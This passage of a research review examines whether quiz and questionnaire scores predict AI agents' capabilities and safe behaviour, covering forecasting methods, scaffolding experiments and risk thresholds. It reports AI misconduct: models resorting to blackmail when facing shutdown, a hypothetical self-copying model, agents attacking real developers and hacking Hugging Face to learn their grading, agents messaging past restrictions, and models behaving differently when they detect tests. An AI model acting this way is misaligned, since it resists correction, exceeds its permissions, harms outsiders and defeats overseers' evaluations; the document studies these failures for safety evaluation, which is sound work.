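Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Predictions for tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words held up well. This is stronger evidence that the approach works, because nobody could have tuned the curves to fit models that did not yet exist. But tasks like these take only one response, so they don't test whether the approach can predict how well models perform as agents.

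### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Next year's models have no general benchmark scores yet, so forecasts of their performance as agents must start from other information. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compares six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training computation. The other four use the date or the computation to predict a measure of general ability, and then predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

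They tested the methods on 38 models and six question benchmarks, fitting each method to some models and predicting others. The method they chose has two steps:

- Elo = a + b × release date
- P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × Elo))

Forecasting from dates and Elo ratings was competitive with the alternatives, and Elo ratings for the leading models are public. The backtest supports using this method to forecast question scores, but it included no agent tasks. Applying the method to agents assumes that their success follows a similar curve.

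Pimpale and colleagues then made separate forecasts for low elicitation, using results from unoptimised agents, and high elicitation, using the best published results. Starace notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high. For the start of 2026, the forecasts were 54 and 87 per cent respectively. Both forecasts use the same date and predicted Elo rating, so the 33-point difference comes entirely from how well people would build and run the agents.

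The high forecast was fairly accurate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9 per cent, about six points below the forecast made nine months earlier. This is one developer's result on one benchmark, so it can't show how reliable the method is. It is also weak evidence about the low forecast, since Anthropic had a strong incentive to get the highest score it could from its own model.

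A forecast like this is useful for planning, such as deciding when a developer will need harder tests or better safeguards, but much less useful for deciding whether to release a model. Two models released on the same day get the same predicted rating, even if one is a small model for summarising emails and the other a large model for programming. Once people have rated the models, the tester can use their actual ratings instead of predicted ones, but the forecast then depends on how well voters' preferences between chatbot answers track skill as an agent.

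### Capability or just size?

Large models tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor that explains most test scores might only measure size. Kearns tried to separate that factor from size, using public results from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from reading a table about penguins to detecting sarcasm.

An ordinary factor model with five factors found a dominant one, which explained 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. It was also related to the number of parameters in the model (R² = 0.47, meaning that size accounted for about half of its variation). Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", which treats size as one cause of capability. For a model j with nⱼ parameters, it is roughly

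fⱼ = w log nⱼ + εⱼ

xⱼ = Lfⱼ + eⱼ

The first term is the capability expected of a model that size. The second, εⱼ, is how far the model's capability is above or below that, perhaps because of its training data. Two 7-billion-parameter models can therefore have the same first term but different values of εⱼ. Kearns also converted the scores with an inverse S-curve that allows for lucky guesses, so that the second equation could be a straight line.

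In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. They corresponded loosely to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and multi-step reasoning. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was mostly a proxy for size.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. A version with the S-curve but without the size term found almost the same three factors, explaining 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The S-curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In a simpler and more informative check, Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but a good deal remains.

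Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a new task. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between the capabilities and the held-out task on the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models, and used it to predict the scores of the rest. The table gives the average squared error on the converted scale.

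| Method | Error on the weaker models used for fitting | Error on the stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws (principal components) | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Both methods that use test scores predicted performance much better than model size alone, so the scores contain information about a new task that a parameter count doesn't. This is probably the best evidence in the thesis for the forecasting approach. Every method did worse on the stronger models, whose performance a risk assessor most needs to predict.

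The structured model's lead over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and if the two methods were equally likely to win each task, it would win at least that many about 18 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of its lead comes from one task, which involves working out when someone could have done something. Without that task, the structured model's error is 0.89 and that of principal components is 0.99.

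All 19 tasks also share a format. The leaderboard counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't fail by refusing or by misformatting its answer. Predicting a model's score on one such task from its scores on the other 18 is much easier than predicting what happens when the model has tools.

### The right order with the wrong scores

Ndzomga's study of agent benchmarks shows that a prediction can rank agents well but estimate their scores poorly. Its predictor and outcome are more alike than in any other study here, because the predictor is a subset of the same agent tasks. The table shows results for the best subset-selection method on each benchmark. An R² of 1 would mean that the predicted scores are exactly right.

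| Agents to predict | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent left out | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Later agents | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents in a new scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, R² became negative when the scaffold was new, meaning the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average score for every agent. The rank correlation still stayed above 0.90.

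A forecast can rank agents correctly and still be far off on their success rates. Suppose a tester predicts success rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent for three agents, and the true rates are 35, 45 and 55. The predicted order is correct, so the rank correlation is 1, but each prediction is 25 percentage points too low, so R² is −8.4. If the developer clears only agents with success rates below 40 per cent, the forecast clears all three, even though two have true rates above that threshold.

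The 25-point error is harmless to someone choosing between agents, because the third agent is still the best. But checking whether an agent has crossed a threshold requires an accurate score, so Ndzomga advises against using the reduced tests for claims about absolute capability.

Even the rank result is narrower than it looks. The table reports the best method for each benchmark, chosen after seeing the results. Averaged over all methods, the figures for a new scaffold are 0.87 and 0.50. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the test on those often means choosing tasks with one scaffold and ranking agents that use the other.

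The subset also counts towards the full score that it predicts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one selection method kept 39 of the 89 tasks. Even if all the tasks were unrelated and equally variable, the score on those 39 would correlate with the total at √(39/89), or 0.66, because it makes up part of the total. The actual rank correlation was about 0.98, so scores on the tasks are clearly related. A general quiz shares no tasks with the agent test it is used to predict, so overlap can't raise its correlation in this way.

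Terminal-Bench provides the most convincing case of stable ranks. It had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, and 51 of them arrived in the three and a half months after launch, many in scaffolds of a new type. Subsets of tasks chosen using the earlier agents' results still ranked the later agents almost perfectly (0.975). The agents varied a lot in ability, which made them easier to rank.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether models, rather than agent systems, keep their rank when the scaffold changes. Hardy and colleagues found that agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranges from very low to high, depending on the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the scaffold setting on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o fell from a tie with Claude Sonnet to last place. However, they ran each combination of model and setting only 15 times, and no model's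 score changed by more than four runs, so the reordering may be due to chance.

### Close rivals and unusual models

The restriction of range that affected Meta's four-model comparison also limits these forecasts, because the studies behind them mostly use models that differ enormously in ability. Suppose a quiz-based factor correlates with agent performance at r = 0.9 across such a group. If a tester then looks only at leading models, whose factor scores have a fraction u of the original spread, the expected correlation is

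ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With a quarter of the spread, the correlation is 0.46. The factor then accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation, down from 81 per cent in the wide group, although the prediction errors are as large as before. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and prediction errors of the same typical size across the range.

Two unrelated abilities can be correlated if both follow the same trend. Suppose that quiz scores and hacking scores each correlate at 0.9 with release date, because developers improve both every year, and have no other connection. The scores will then correlate with each other at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), but the correlation will be zero among models released on the same day.

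Kearns's adjustment for size deals with only part of this problem. A model from 2025 can be far better than one of the same size from 2022, so some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may reflect newer methods and more training data. Many entries on the leaderboard are also modified copies of the same few models. The second earlier factor study, which used the same leaderboard, cut 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. Kearns kept nearly all the entries, so the 4,395 models provide less evidence than 4,395 independent models would.

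A correlation due to a shared trend can still be useful for forecasting. If quiz scores and agent performance improve together for another year, a forecast based on the trend will be right whatever the cause. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, for example, fits an S-curve to the high end of the scores that models reach with a given amount of training computation, rather than to the average. The high end is closer to what a risk assessor wants to know, since it describes what a developer could achieve with good training methods.

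Such forecasts fail when a model departs from the trend. A developer might train a small model heavily on records of successful attacks. This would barely change its general scores or size, but could make it a much better hacker than we would predict from either. In the factor model, this skill belongs to the error term e, which a forecast based on f leaves out. In the earlier illustration, special training that added 2 to the log-odds would raise a model with a factor score of 1 from 12 to 50 per cent.

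How much this matters depends on how specialised hacking is. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that scale predicts overall scores moderately well and scores on individual tasks less well. In Kearns's results for the stronger models, the structured model's error ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 4.84 for a logic puzzle about who is lying. Both are short multiple-choice tasks that might seem to need similar skills. Nobody could have known which one the general factor would predict well without testing models on both, and nobody can know how well it predicts an agent's ability to attack a network without testing agents on that task.

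## Whether answers about safe behaviour predict what agents do

Even a perfect forecast of how well an agent could attack a network would not show whether it would do so without being told to. That depends on the agent's propensity, which developers also often measure with questions. The model reads a short description of a situation, then picks the action it would take or judges which action is right. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited collection of such tests, casts the model as a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

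Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these tests questionnaire-style assessments and doubt that they reveal much about agents. Concluding from the answers that a model is safe requires two assumptions. One is scaffold-generalization, that the model's answers match what it would do inside the scaffolds people build around it. The other is situation-generalization, that its behaviour in a few situations carries over to all the others that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on scaffold-generalization because agent tests also depend on situation-generalization.

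### What changes when a model can act

In their main example, a model works inside an AI company and has found an email saying that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow. The model can write and run code, and it could secretly copy itself. The prompt ends with the question "Will you create a copy of yourself or not?"

An agent in that position would receive much messier inputs. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's mock-up, colleagues arrange lunch and gossip about a rival's agent, a fire safety policy is open, and an email mentions that a new model arrives tomorrow. A file browser shows a folder with instructions for updating the company's models. The agent is never told that it faces a choice. It might never connect the facts, in which case a "yes" on the questionnaire would make it look more dangerous than it is. It might also take steps towards copying itself without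 ever being asked the question in the form that its safety training prepared it for.

A model answers the questionnaire with yes or no, while an agent can combine any actions its tools allow. Each step of a harmful plan may look harmless on its own.

Interaction over many steps matters even if the model's answers describe its conduct perfectly. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, and a questionnaire measures this exactly, giving the model a score of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, a run of 500 steps has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one unauthorised action (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Real steps also depend on each other, since an agent that has hit several obstacles may be more likely to try something drastic than one that has just started.

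The last difference is internal processing. A scaffold can prompt the model to plan and give it a memory, while a model answering a questionnaire usually has to respond immediately. More thinking doesn't necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models became better at resisting harmful requests after they were trained to reason about written safety rules before responding.

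### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Despite all these differences, a questionnaire could still work if the model could accurately predict how it would act as an agent and its answers matched those predictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see little reason to expect such accuracy. A model's initial training text contains no record of its behaviour because people wrote it before the model existed, and later training does little to reward self-prediction.

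Some experiments do suggest that models can describe their own behaviour. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code could report that tendency without being trained to report it. Models can also learn to predict some of their own responses better than other models can predict them, but this holds only for simple properties, such as the second character of a reply, and not for longer outputs. An agent's conduct over hundreds of steps in an unfamiliar scaffold is much harder to predict. Even a model that could predict its own conduct might instead give the answer most likely to please the questioner.

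People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a 2018 study by Bostyn and colleagues in which people's answers to hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas did not predict what they did when they faced a real one. Psychologists still use questionnaires, but they check which answers go with which behaviour. The comparison with people is therefore a good reason to demand evidence that a questionnaire works, but it doesn't show that none could.

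### How strong is the evidence for a gap?

Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect is about capability. Scaffolds that raise scores on maths puzzles show that agents can do more, but not that they are more willing to cause harm. Other evidence concerns models' sensitivity to wording, which makes both questionnaire answers and quiz scores unreliable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averaging over wordings would solve this, because behaviours often differ in kind rather than amount. But a tester could count how often a model picks the harmful option across fifty wordings and compare that with how often agents built on the model take the harmful action.

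The studies that compare chat with action are more relevant:

- Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without any trick to get round their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents that use a web browser.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.
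- Lynch and colleagues put agents in scenarios where they faced being shut down. Models from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail, in up to 96 per cent of cases.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' result comes closest to supporting the argument, because the same model passed one kind of test and failed the other. But the experiment started from a misaligned model, so it shows that a gap between answers and behaviour can exist, not how common it is. The blackmail figure is the top of a range, and it isn't evidence of a gap because there are no matching questionnaire answers to compare it with.

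The refusal studies show that agents are less safe on the whole than the same models in chat. As with forecasts of capability, chat scores could still rank the agents correctly by safety, but a model that passed a fixed threshold in chat might fail it badly as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's weakest argument is that people would have little incentive to develop scaffolds if answers from a bare model could reveal the scaffolds' effects. People build scaffolds to get work done, and would do so even if they could predict the results exactly.

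They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question. They suggest testing assessments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have trained to have a known bad tendency. If an assessment catches these models often enough, across various scaffolds and situations, it measures at least something relevant. Passing this test would not settle the matter, because a model that hides its tendencies from testers may be harder to catch than one that researchers trained to have a bad tendency.

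### The same questions inside three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, an experiment by David Gringras of Harvard University, tested part of this assumption on a large scale. Gringras gave six models, in their February 2026 versions, questions from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ, the bias benchmark (800 questions).
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers or repeats common misconceptions (817 questions).
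- XSTest and OR-Bench, which together test whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones that sound harmful (500 prompts).
- A sycophancy test, in which someone expresses strong opinions and the model has to resist simply agreeing (500 questions).

Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second call to the same model reviewed the draft answer for problems such as bias and falsehood, and the model could then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined their answers. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and methods publicly before collecting the data. After exclusions, the analysis covered 60,112 scored responses.

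| Set-up | Safe responses (%) | Change from direct (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9 | | |
| ReAct | 75.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6 | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat average changes of less than 2 points as negligible. In a statistical test, the effects of the ReAct and critic scaffolds both fell within that margin. This is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

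The averages hide large differences, partly because "safe" means something different on each benchmark. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised XSTest and OR-Bench scores by 8.4. Within BBQ, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage contained the answer, but raised it from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the passage didn't and the right response was to say so. A critic that looks for bias may make a model reluctant to answer even when the passage contains the answer.

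A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the reviewing instructions. The most aggressive instructions about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while equally aggressive instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. These results are descriptive and lack the statistical tests Gringras had planned, but they suggest that the wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure.

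### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a simple fault in how questions are split up. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the call that splits up the question usually leaves the answer options out of the sub-questions, so the workers answer it as an open question. The final call is given the original options and has to choose between them using the workers' answers.

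In 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras logged, answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Gringras then tested a version that gave every worker the options, using 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions and five models. Out of 1,000 responses per condition, 854 were safe with direct prompting, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60 per cent of the loss overall, ranging from 91 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4 Maverick. The new version also told workers to consider the options, so this instruction may explain some of the recovery.

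At most part of the 7.3-point drop reflects a decline in the models' willingness to behave well. The fault that lost the lettered options could also matter outside a benchmark, because a real pipeline might drop an instruction not to contact anyone outside the company, and the worker would then not know to follow it.

### Question format

Gringras tested format separately because of the missing options. Five models answered 220 matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and in a scaffold that gave every worker the full question. The table shows the main results and includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison.

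| Benchmark | Multiple-choice (% safe or correct) | Open-ended (% safe or correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, while the scaffold barely changed the totals within either format. Listing the options may help a model choose a correct answer it couldn't produce unaided, which would explain the MMLU result. On the sycophancy test, the options include an answer that agrees with the user, which may make some models more likely to agree.

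Part of the difference may come from the grading, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures, not as changes in how safe the models are.

The question format also changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple-choice form (57.1 against 42.1 per cent), but Opus did better in open-ended form (75.0 against 60.0). This comparison used only 70 questions, so the figures are rough. Still, if the format can reverse which of two models appears more sycophantic in conversation, the questionnaire is an unreliable basis for predicting what either would do with tools.

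### Models that moved in opposite directions

The same scaffold could make one model look much safer and another much less safe. The table shows the percentage-point change from direct prompting. Gemini has no sycophancy result because a different version of the model had answered those questions.

| Model | Direct (% safe) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
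| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent and raised Llama's from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. The average change across the five models was only 0.4 points, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

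Gringras found a possible explanation in the sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7 per cent of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 46.0 per cent of the time when they didn't. Llama showed a similar pattern and included the details about half as often as Opus. This exploratory analysis can't show that the details caused the sycophancy, since the questions that prompted them may have differed in other ways.

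A scaffold with a small average effect can also change how models rank. For the five models with results on all four benchmarks, the rank correlation with direct prompting, calculated from the table, is 0.90 for ReAct, 0.30 for map-reduce and about 0.15 for the critic. The critic's average effect was less than a point, but the order of four of the five models still changed. Those four scored within two points of each other with the critic, which is the main reason for its low correlation.

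Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5 per cent. These figures understate how much scaffolds matter for prediction. Outcomes differ between benchmarks partly because some benchmarks are harder, and a scaffold's effects cancel out in the average when it improves some models' results and worsens others'.

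A composite safety score has an estimated reliability, as generalizability theory defines it, of 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between a model's composite score and its average over comparable conditions, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Nobody can yet rely on a composite score, although the experiment doesn't show that one is useless. Gringras advises against using one to decide whether to deploy a model.

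Another caution is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the six models. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### A questionnaire inside a scaffold

The ReAct and critic scaffolds had small average effects on safety, which is evidence against the idea that any scaffold makes a model less safe. If running a model in a loop were enough to undo its safety training, the effects should have been larger.

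But every run in Gringras's study ended with an answer to a question, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. No agent could send an email, delete a file or reach another computer. Of the four differences that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe, the ReAct and critic scaffolds mainly changed the internal processing and added a little interaction. The inputs stayed short, and the outputs were still mostly answer letters. The results suggest that making a model reason or review its work has little average effect on its answers, but they can't show what happens when the output is a command that a computer will run.

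This may explain why the studies of harmful requests found large differences between chat and agents while Gringras mostly did not. The agents in those studies had harmful tasks to carry out, not just questions to answer. Map-reduce also fits this explanation, because it was the scaffold that changed what the model read, and it had by far the largest effect.

Gringras acknowledges this limit, calling bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal proxy properties. The experiment did not test hacking, help with weapons or deception of the developer. Its results for individual models support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's scepticism more than its averages do, because even on harmless questions, a scaffold's effect on one model could not be predicted from its effect on the others.

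### Unauthorised actions in the 2026 evaluations

Evaluations with real tools have produced behaviour that these benchmarks could not. In the July 2026 tests where agents targeted real people and organisations, AISI found unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber misuse filters switched off, took the other two. Seven models took part, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

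The agents' task was to solve a security challenge. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted on Willison's blog, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

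OpenAI had a larger incident the same month. According to AI as Normal Technology, a series of essays on AI and society, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. METR investigated in August and put the number at about 700 of some 1,200 agents. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

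In these cases the agents were pursuing an assigned task, and they took the harmful action to finish it or to learn how to score well. A questionnaire item about whether it is acceptable to attack a stranger's software project leaves out the failed attempts that came before the decision. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can take unauthorised actions in long runs.

The counts are much weaker evidence about what a questionnaire would have predicted, because they would be the same however it had rated the models. To judge its predictions, we would need the same models' answers from before the incident. If a questionnaire had rated Mythos 5 the least safe of the seven models, the incident would look like a success for the questionnaire, although chance alone would put the right model last one time in seven. If it had rated Mythos 5 the safest, the incident would look like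 a failure.

In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents took no such action, so a model's answer that it wouldn't attack outsiders would have been correct for most runs. Incident reports come from evaluations in which something went wrong, so a fair test of prediction would also have to include evaluations in which nothing did.

Whether an incident happens also depends on what the agent can reach. According to AI as Normal Technology, AI safety researchers see the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure to give the agents the right goals, while security specialists see it as a company's neglect of basic precautions. The essay largely sides with the security specialists and argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack. A questionnaire about a model's values could not have revealed that its testers would leave a route to the internet open.

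Repeated simulations give better data because they include the runs in which nothing happens. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra, with its cyber filters off, and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could ask the same models matching questions and check whether the answers track these rates, ideally with many more than two models.

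### When a model recognises a test

Questionnaires and agent tests both give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research showing that models can often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts, and that they behave differently when they detect a test. A short, tidy moral dilemma is probably easy to recognise as a test. Realistic agent tests are harder to recognise from the prompt, but an agent can use its tools to investigate. When AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite measures to prevent this.

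The error could go in either direction. A model may behave better in a test than in deployment if it is trying to pass, but it may behave worse if it treats everything around it as fictional and assumes that nobody can get hurt. The technical paper that Willison quotes leaves it unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real people. If it took them for part of the exercise, its actions show a dangerous inability to tell a test from the real world more than a willingness to harm anyone. A questionnaire about its values might then have missed the problem even if every answer was honest.

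## Setting and applying a fixed risk threshold

However uncertain the scores are, a developer eventually has to use them to make a yes-or-no decision about risk. Licensing bodies have the same problem when they test nurses, because no exact score separates safe nurses from unsafe ones. Psychometricians have methods for choosing a pass mark, but these methods need kinds of evidence that are scarce for cyber risk.

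### How examiners choose a pass mark

William Angoff, an American psychometrician, described the best-known method for setting a cut score in 1971. A panel of experts pictures a borderline candidate, someone just good enough to pass. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Each expert's estimates add up to the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these totals across the panel becomes the cut score. For example, an expert who gives estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a five-question test expects the candidate to score 3 out of 5.

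The contrasting-groups method starts from real candidates instead. Judges sort them into competent and not competent, using evidence other than the test, such as supervisors' reports. The examiner then looks for the test score that best separates the two groups.

Suppose a test for dangerous models covers equal numbers of safe and dangerous models. The safe models average 40 points and the dangerous ones 60, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves cross at 50, and a threshold there misclassifies 16 per cent of each group.

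A threshold of 50 is best only if both mistakes are equally bad. Clearing a dangerous model (a miss) may be much worse than flagging a safe one (a false alarm). If a miss is ten times as harmful, the threshold that minimizes total harm is 50 − (10²/20) × ln 10, or about 38.5. Misses then fall to 1.6 per cent of dangerous models, but false alarms rise to 56 per cent of safe ones.

### Who is the borderline candidate?

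An Angoff panel for hacking agents would have to picture an agent that is only just dangerous. Nobody has much experience with such agents, whereas a nursing examiner has usually trained many borderline nurses. Experience with people may also mislead the panel. Cybench's difficulty labels are based on how quickly human contestants solved the tasks, yet three of the four models that Meta tested solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones. That could be luck, since each solved only one hard task, but Meta also warns that the labels don't always reflect how models perform.

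A quiz would also give very different scores to two equally dangerous agents if one remembers the facts and the other looks them up. The panel therefore has no single score to estimate for that level of danger.

The contrasting-groups method needs a group of models known to be dangerous from evidence other than the test. Disasters would be the clearest evidence, but the threshold is supposed to prevent them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named the first model that the company had placed at its highest level of cyber capability, so using that classification would give a group of only one model.

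Testers could use substitutes, such as whether an agent completes a cyber range with active defenders, or how much better novices do against the same targets with the agent than without it. Security experts could also read the agents' logs without seeing the scores. Someone would still have to decide which range result, or how much help, counts as dangerous. But it is better to make that judgement about these results than about a quiz score, because experts can argue sensibly about whether automating a break-in at a well-protected company would be serious, while nobody has good grounds for saying whether a score of 62 per cent on WMDP is.

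### A system exactly on the line

Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply with a short test. Suppose the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate, and a system's true rate is exactly 50 per cent. On 40 independent tasks, the number it solves follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. About 13 per cent of the time, the system will solve 16 or fewer, giving a measured rate at least ten percentage points below the threshold.

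The table shows how often three possible rules would clear that system, and how often they would clear one whose true rate is only 30 per cent.

| Clear the system if it solves | True rate 50% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 or fewer of 40 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 or fewer of 40 | 13% | 94% |
| 14 or fewer of 40 | 4% | 81% |

The strictest rule nearly always catches the system on the line, but it also flags the weaker system about one time in five.

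The calculation assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from a large pool, half of which the system can solve, but real tasks often come in clusters. If the 40 tasks formed ten groups of four, and the system solved either all or none of each group, it would solve 16 or fewer 38 per cent of the time. With 400 independent tasks, a shortfall of ten percentage points or more would happen less than once in 10,000 times. However, adding tasks reduces the error from chance but not the error from a poor scaffold.

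### When a quiz stands in for the agent test

If the developer uses a quiz instead of testing agents, the errors depend on the correlation between the two scores. Suppose the quiz and agent scores are jointly normal across models, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter. Suppose also that both thresholds are at the median, so half of the models are above each one.

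The chance that a model is above the line as an agent but below it on the quiz is then 1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π, where r is the correlation. Half of all agents are above the line, so the share of those agents that the quiz misses is twice as large:

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

If quiz scores and risk are uncorrelated, the quiz misses half of the agents above the line, as a coin toss would. By symmetry, it wrongly flags the same share of the agents below the line.

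The developer can reduce the misses by lowering the quiz threshold. The last two columns of the table show roughly what happens if the threshold is low enough to miss only 5 per cent of the agents above the line.

| Correlation | Missed, both thresholds at the median | Models the quiz clears if it misses only 5% | Agents below the line that it still flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 78% |
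| 0.8 | 20% | 28% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 44% | 18% |

CyberMetric's correlation was about 0.8 across the wide range of models in the Shanghai results. With a correlation of 0.8, the developer would avoid 28 per cent of the agent tests and miss one in twenty of the agents it was looking for.

Setting the thresholds at the median also favours the quiz, because a danger threshold is likely to be near the top of the range. With both thresholds at the 90th percentile and a correlation of 0.8, the quiz misses about 44 per cent of the agents above the danger threshold, although it flags only 5 per cent of the others. Real scores may also not be normally distributed, particularly when many models score near the top of a quiz. The relevant correlation is the one among the models the developer applies the rule to, and it is usually lower when those models have similar capabilities.

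Whether these miss rates are acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the developer should flag a model whenever its probability of being dangerous is above F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged model. Another month of testing does little harm compared with a serious attack. Full safeguards are a greater burden. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to find and fix their own security flaws.

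### What the current rules specify

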